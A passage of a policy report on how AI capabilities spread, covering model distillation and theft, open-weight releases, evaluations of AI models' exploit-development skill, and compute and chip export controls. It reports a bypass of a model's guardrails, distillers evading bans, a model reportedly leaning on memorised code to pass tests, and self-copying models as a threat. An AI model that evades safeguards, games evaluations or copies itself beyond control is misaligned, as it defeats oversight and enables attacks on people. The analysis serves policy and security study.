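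Outsiders can hardly measure asset gain because the assets are secret, but it could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

One objection to treating any of these gains as a separate route is that most striking demonstrations, including Google's Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so access to a good model remained the main constraint. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still sets a limit, but reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require a frontier model. Both points seem right. Tools and extra computation cannot supply a capability on their own, but they let someone achieve the same result with a weaker model.

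### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers from a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation makes it cheaper to reach a level of capability that another model has already reached, but copying alone does not take the student beyond that level.

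Most public information about distillation between rivals comes from the American companies that object to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

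By September, Anthropic was reporting further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. An earlier letter to two senators put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The periods overlap, so the two counts should not be added. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February letter to Congress, described in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, and against Moonshot at the end of September, reported in Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

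Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in these claims because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the two companies championed the investigation into the practice. The American government has taken their side. CyberScoop reported that a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and Moonshot has denied developing its models this way.

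Even if every count is accurate, the number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried but not how much its model improved. A White House memorandum says distillers fail to reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. If so, a company whose model refuses every dangerous question could still pass on the abilities it is trying to withhold. The claim deserves independent testing because it supports Anthropic's case for stricter rules,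 but it is plausible, since reasoning and programming are useful for many harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

Distillers also seem able to switch sources. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays anonymous claims that Chinese labs turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic improved its defences. Anthropic believes those defences had cut distillers' data collection by 90 to 99 percent. Nobody has published records confirming the switch to OpenAI's model. Some developers reportedly also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, which closing the developers' own accounts does not prevent.

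### Stolen, downloaded and specialised models

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole capability without paying for its training. A thief, an insider or a careless employee could also make the weights public, and a single lapse in security would then give the capability to every later user. Stealing access to a model is less dangerous, because the company can cancel a stolen API key (a credential that lets software call a model over the internet) but not a copy of the weights. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks.

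Open-weight models are publicly available, so no one needs to steal them. The developer has already done the expensive training, and users can fine-tune the model for their own purposes, which may include weakening its safeguards. Pilz, Heim and Brown call the spread of released parameters irreversible. The danger of this route at any given time therefore depends on how capable the best released model is.

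A builder with suitable data can make a small specialised model without using a strong one. The $5 image classifier shows how cheap a narrow task can become. The evidence on specialised data also supports this, though it suggests that data, rather than computation, could be the obstacle. This route probably works best for well-defined problems with plenty of examples to learn from. A general model is better suited to breaking into an unfamiliar computer network, which requires planning, programming and responding to surprises.

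### Are the routes independent?

Pathways are independent if they share no step. Extra computation and better tools are not independent pathways, because both must be applied to an existing model. They add to the other pathways, making each more dangerous.

Distillation, theft and the modification of open-weight models all require that someone else has already trained a strong model. While only a few companies have a capability and none has released the weights, those companies control the models that all three routes start from. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. This is only weak evidence that restricting access prevents distillation, because Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects.

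Once somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, distillers can use it as a teacher too, and no company can ban those who run it on their own machines. Tom's Hardware repeats a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. If Moonshot had distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, one closed model would have contributed to several later models. Better protection of the closed model would have reduced that contribution at the start, but it would do little about models already in circulation.

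An important unknown is therefore how much the makers of open-weight models depend on distillation. Stronger defences at a few American companies would lengthen these makers' lag behind the frontier if most of their progress comes from distillation, but would barely change it if most comes from their own research. The speed of algorithmic progress alone could explain much of the catching up, and Epoch AI says that distillation is not the whole explanation.

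Every route also needs chips, but in very different amounts. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a rate of algorithmic progress at which a model that required 10,000 of them in 2022 required about 1,000 in 2024. Anthropic says large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too, a claim that helps its argument for export controls. Someone who has downloaded or stolen a finished model needs only enough machines to run it, and can rent them. A rule aimed at large training clusters would therefore miss most users of existing models.

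Published research also links the routes. A better training method can help an independent developer, a distiller and someone fine-tuning an open-weight model in the same month, so routes that seem separate can become feasible together. Nobody can withdraw the method once it is published. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, however, that the largest developers gain most from some of these methods.

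The two main ways to obtain a capability that only the leading closed models have are to train a strong model and to gain access to someone else's. A small specialised model is a third way if the task is narrow enough. After an open-weight release, many more people can use the capability, but they all depend on that release until another developer publishes a model of similar strength.

| Route | What it depends on | Who can use it |
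|---|---|---|
| Training a comparable model | Thousands of advanced chips, skilled staff, data and good methods | Large companies and states, with smaller developers following as costs fall |
| More computation at use | An existing model that benefits from longer reasoning, and machines to run it | Anyone with access to such a model who can pay for the extra use |
| Tools and scaffolds | A competent model and programming skill, or a published design | Skilled programmers at first, and many others once a design is public |
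| Restricted assets | A competent model and secret data, expertise or hardware | Governments and a few of their contractors |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, and chips to train the student | AI developers, including some with much less compute than the leaders |
| Stolen or leaked weights | A strong model, a failure of security, and machines to run the copy | Capable thieves and insiders, or anyone if the weights become public |
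| Modified open-weight model | A developer's decision to release a model, some skill, and rented or owned machines | Many companies, groups and individuals |
| Small specialised model | A narrow task, suitable data and modest compute | Research groups, companies and others who have the data |

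## How soon did restricted hacking capabilities appear in other models?

Researchers have measured how quickly new routes to hacking capabilities open. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that turned software flaws into working attacks far more often than its predecessors, and gave it only to selected defenders. OpenAI matched part of that performance the same month. By about the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that scored almost as well on one important test. But in October that model failed at a realistic task that two closed models completed.

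### From one company to a public download

Breaking into software takes two skills. The first, vulnerability discovery, is finding a flaw. The second, exploit development, is using a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't, such as running an intruder's program. AI models became good at finding flaws before they were much use at exploiting them.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected organisations could use it for defence under a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication, that exploit development was one of the main reasons for this caution. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox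 browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did well on some of the same tests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, and AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

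GPT-5.5 was still the weaker of the two. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). On Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and no other model succeeded. Epoch AI thinks some people judged the two models equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or because both models were near the maximum score on the benchmarks then available.

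Another possible route opened on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes it as the same underlying model with guardrails that divert high-risk security questions to a safer fallback. Anyone who got past the guardrails might reach the restricted capability. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, citing a reported way around the safeguards and worries about foreign access.

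The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, the first strong open-weight model of the summer, on 16 June. SecureWorld ran a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported fears among security researchers that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper. Government tests put the model's overall hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

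Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and at first only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks later, after safety checks, which would be less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

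### The UK estimate of four to seven months

AISI published its estimate of the lag in July, before GLM-5.3 existed. It used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 tasks that each required a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI then looked for closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between the release dates.

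The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model attempted it ten times.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Performance on The Last Ones | Cost of a full range run |
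|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | As far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

A full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. The open models were cheaper and only a few months behind, at least until they stopped making progress. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

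In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The new range of 4 to 7 months suggests that open models are catching up, but it is based on two models and overlaps with the old range. The narrow-task result is better supported. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and a budget 20 times larger, each open model still matched the same closed ones. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

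The estimate applies to the day an open model comes out. The gap between the best open and closed models then grows as closed models improve, until a better open model is released. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI warns that these tests don't support inferences about other capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's lag varied by capability. Across all of CAISI's tests, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but its hacking was only four months behind. The lag for biology or persuasion could differ by much more, since the training data, tests and developers' priorities all differ. AISI also said its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

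### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of that question. CAISI assessed it in September and called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking that it had examined. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* reports that an index built from four benchmarks put the model about four months behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4 percent of the tasks on one benchmark but only 9.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit real flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs.

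Anthropic published its own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It concludes that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The central comparison uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent). If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The interval should be wider, because repeated attempts on the same flaw are likely to succeed or fail together.

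On a harder internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, as did GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. With so few successes, the two-point difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little, but GLM-5.3 could evidently take control of some programs that GLM-5.2 could not.

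Anthropic also had human researchers work with GLM-5.3. In one session the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit from public information about two known flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and it cost $20.40.

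Anthropic was again assessing a competitor, as in its accusations about distillation, and it chose which tests to run and publish. CAISI's assessment supports the broad finding, though the American government has its own rivalry with China. Epoch AI provides better support, having used GLM-5.3 to find flaws in Firefox and build an exploit that could take files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic is therefore not the only source of evidence that GLM-5.3 can develop serious exploits, but the claim that the model equals Mythos Preview depends mostly on the ExploitBench result.

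### Tests of whole attacks

Results are mixed on tests that require a model to complete a longer attack. In November, *Wired* reported that Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, had tested models on two simulated corporate networks. The second was harder because a model had to break into one company and use that access to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme, achieved about 81 percent of the objectives overall, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. On the harder network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21, a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 overall. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so someone could afford many more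 attempts with DeepSeek.

The security company Irregular found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the company's 13 multistage scenarios at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The sets of scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

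GLM-5.3's score of 3 out of 13, or 23 percent, is not directly comparable to the 29.2 percent that Epoch AI lists for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. Irregular counted a scenario for GLM-5.3 if any run succeeded, while the 29.2 percent is the share of all runs that succeeded. A model that succeeded once in ten runs at each of three scenarios and failed every other run would get 3 out of 13 by Irregular's count, but only about 2 percent of its runs would have succeeded.

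The clearest evidence of a gap comes from a comparison by Hacktron, another security company. In October a researcher disclosed php2shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. He had found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made available to vetted researchers. Hacktron gave five models an exploit that worked on one type of server and asked them to adapt it to another type, which Hacktron had set up in an isolated environment.

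| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Succeeded on a local copy, failed on the target | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed at the first stage | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed at the first stage | Over 18 h | $120 |

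Each open model had at least three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol needed, so lack of time does not explain the failures. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about as much as the two successful models, so a small budget does not explain all of them either. But Hacktron reports only one result per model, on a single task. If all five models were equally capable and exactly two succeeded by luck, there would be a one in ten chance that those two were the closed models. Hacktron also suspected before the test that open models were weaker at this kind of work. It says they had been little use when it attempted other difficult exploits, although they were good at finding and exploiting common flaws in websites.

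### Why similar scores can hide a gap in use

A benchmark cannot distinguish between two models that both score close to the maximum. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test built from past software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had already said in June it thought CyberGym was essentially saturated. Two months after Z.ai's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the php2shell task and GLM-5.3 did not.

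Small differences in reliability also grow over a long attack. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and another 90 percent. They would score similarly on a test of single steps. But if an attack has 20 steps and one failure ends it, the first model completes 36 percent of its attacks and the second 12 percent. Real models can often recover from a mistake. This narrows the gap if the weaker model recovers as well as the stronger one, and widens it if not. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 and DeepSeek's lower score in Vals's harder scenario fit this pattern.

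Scores may also partly measure memory. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Comparing a remembered original with an altered copy is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. But Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory could inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking.

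ExploitBench specifies the flaw a model should exploit and provides a prepared environment. In the php2shell task, the model had a working exploit but had to discover from outside how the target differed from the original server. Most attackers face that kind of uncertainty. They may also have to avoid a security team, and AISI's ranges do not include one.

Other differences between tests and real use also favour the open models. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, it switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, as well as monitoring that might identify him. The closed models' scores therefore overstate what he could get from them, while anyone can use an open model's full capabilities. A skilled person can also help a weaker model past a step where it would otherwise stop,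 as Anthropic's researchers may have done with GLM-5.3. In practice, the gap between open and closed models is probably wider for an amateur who depends on the model to do everything than for an expert.

### What happened after the open release

If GLM-5.3 had given every criminal the abilities of Mythos Preview, we might expect a visible rise in successful attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that there was little public sign of one. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. Critical disclosures, including php2shell, then came in a wave that some people called "Black October".

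In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects an expensive period of instability while companies repair their software. He also notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

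Lambert's inference requires GLM-5.3 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. If it is less capable, as Hacktron's comparison with a later Mythos model suggests, then the quiet month after its release is weaker evidence of what a Mythos leak would have done. Timing also weakens the inference, because Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, whereas an attacker in April would have met software that nobody had yet repaired. Still, the quiet month is evidence against the prediction that releasing a model as strong as GLM-5.3 would cause immediate and obvious disaster.

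Millions of servers were vulnerable to php2shell, and attackers were scanning for them, but by 26 October there was no convincing public evidence of successful large-scale attacks. Hacktron suggests that the gap between models may explain this, because attackers may have had only open models, which could not adapt the exploit. It also offers an explanation unrelated to AI, that stolen data is hard to sell and hacking can lead to prison. Both explanations fit the lack of evidence, and defenders who rely on the first would be exposed as soon as a better open model came out.

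### How many routes were open

Simple vulnerability discovery was probably already possible through several independent pathways before April. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one, but there is other evidence. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview then gave them one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

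There were fewer routes to a model that could develop exploits for a modern browser. In April, the only routes were through two American companies, each of which could restrict access. After August, people could also use Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, but it was the only open model that could do the hardest tasks in Anthropic's tests. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, people without access to a leading closed model would probably have had to wait for another developer to release a comparable one. Now that the weights are public, restrictions on Mythos can't stop people from using GLM-5.3.

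Some leading closed models still cannot carry out the most difficult attacks. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted path for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had managed the php2shell task, failed every time. These results suggest that the best closed models were well beyond the level that open models were approaching. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test does not show that they could break into any well-defended company.

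The next open-weight model may soon close part of that gap. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Better software around a model might also help. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that it can make smaller open models equal to frontier ones, although Hacktron's experience with difficult exploits gives some reason for doubt. If Z.ai's account is complete, a developer with a good general model can add much of the hacking skill by training it further, and DeepSeek and Moonshot already have such models.

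## What can controls on chips, compute and data still achieve?

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot cannot recall the models they have released, but they need chips and data to train the next ones. Rules on these inputs can limit how many developers train strong models and how soon, but they do little about a capability that people can already download.

### Why regulators start with chips

Officials can detect, measure and withhold chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, and few companies can make chips. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories rely on a few suppliers for specialised memory and for the machines that print the circuits.

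Sastry and colleagues see three uses for control over chips. Officials can find out who is training large models, steer computing power towards or away from particular developers, and enforce other rules by withholding it. All three mainly affect attempts to train a comparable model and, to a lesser extent, large-scale distillation.

### How a compute threshold works

Developers can estimate the number of operations a training run will use, so a compute threshold can apply before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough guide to danger.

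The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, to tell the government about their training plans, safety measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. It requires developers to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents but, like the EU rules and Biden's order, does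 not ban models above the threshold.

Better training methods erode a fixed threshold. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves g-fold each year, it will need C/g^t operations after t years. It reaches a threshold T when

t = log(C/T) / log(g)

If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the requirement will fall to a threshold of 10^25 in about 2.1 years with efficiency improving threefold a year, or in one year with efficiency improving tenfold.

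| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold improvement | Operations needed, tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After that point, a developer could build a model with the same capability and owe none of the duties that the threshold triggers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Commission can change the threshold, but that the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. The paper also cites researchers who want the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26.

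Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only those models should be 25 times higher after two years. A threshold meant to cover a fixed capability should be nine times lower by then, even at the slower rate of improvement in the table. Because one threshold can't serve both purposes, governments could set several, with lighter duties at the lower ones, but low thresholds cover many harmless models. Only two models had used more than 10^23 operations by 2017, and over 200 had done so when *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared.

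### Routes that a threshold misses

Someone can train a model below a training compute threshold and then improve its results by letting it reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that this works up to a point. On a test of difficult science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that larger models reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although he describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Scores levelled off in every period he examined, so a cap on training compute still limits what longer reasoning can achieve.

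He is more worried that a developer could use long reasoning to generate training data for a better model of the same size. This has become much cheaper, since the cost of running one standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year. It is impossible to tell from his data whether companies are already improving their models this way.

Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold, because the student model's developer does not have to repeat the teacher model's training. The EU's rule on synthetic data could count some of that compute, but a company that has secretly distilled a rival's model is unlikely to declare it. Ansari notes that American, British and EU regulators have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent way to check whether a developer has used distillation, or split a training run into smaller parts, to avoid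 a threshold.

Specialised biological models may need so little compute that they fall below any practical threshold. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used very little compared with leading language models. Researchers made MegaSyn, a model for drug discovery, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The candidates were not weapons, but the example shows that a small model can be dangerous. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That would have covered more of these models, but a lower threshold also becomes less effective over time, as a higher one does.

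### Chip export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS previously refused licences by default, but now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets conditions such as independent testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exports of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips are still illegal.

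Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the export ban this way.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates that amount to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to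 obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

The limit looks strict by today's standards. If each chip averaged 400 trillion operations per second, 760 of them would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They would take just over a year to perform 10^25, which in two years' time might be enough to reach the capability that takes 10^26 today.

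The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, which doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. Its legal basis is open to question too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The rule tightened control over the chips used to train models, but it also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exports of model weights that BIS had already stopped enforcing.

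Smuggling is another way around the ban. In November the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In one case, three people associated with the manufacturer Super Micro allegedly helped send about $2.5 billion of servers to China, using dummy servers to hide the shipments. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* notes that no court has established the allegations and that the company is not a defendant. In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling another $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

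Investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. They had announced no charges by early December. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target, in their smuggling investigations.

Criminal cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators have found. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. If so, they could only have rented or smuggled the chips. DePue made the claim on social media and inferred it from the models themselves, so it is weaker evidence than shipping records would be.

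### Slowing a rival and preventing a capability

Export controls can keep Chinese developers behind American ones, even if the controls don't deny them any particular capability for long. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. These figures are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, and Singh cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it will be a quarter by the end of 2026.

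Suppose the new rule removed that entire third, and a developer's largest training run shrank in proportion. The developer could train the same model as before once its methods were 1.5 times as efficient. That would take 4.4 months if efficiency improved threefold a year and 2.1 months if it improved tenfold. The delay would be shorter if the developer obtained other chips in the meantime. ChinaTalk's estimate of six months is for the increase in America's lead in compute, not for this delay.

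A longer lead may be valuable in a military or commercial rivalry, where each side compares its best model with the other's. But if the concern is that criminals will obtain a tool for exploiting browsers, the important date is the first release of a model that can do this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 nearly four years after the export controls began. The controls may have delayed the release, but we don't know by how much, and they have almost no effect on people who now run the model on a few rented machines.

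### Barnett's case for preventing dangerous training

Barnett describes much stricter compute controls for governments that come to see AI development as unacceptably dangerous. These governments would ban training above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters of chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, and inspect each other for compliance. People could still use existing models. MIRI's proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties begin, and require approval for runs above 10^22.

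Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime impractical, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued gains in training efficiency; new AI methods, including heavier use of inference; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can operate and copy itself without people |
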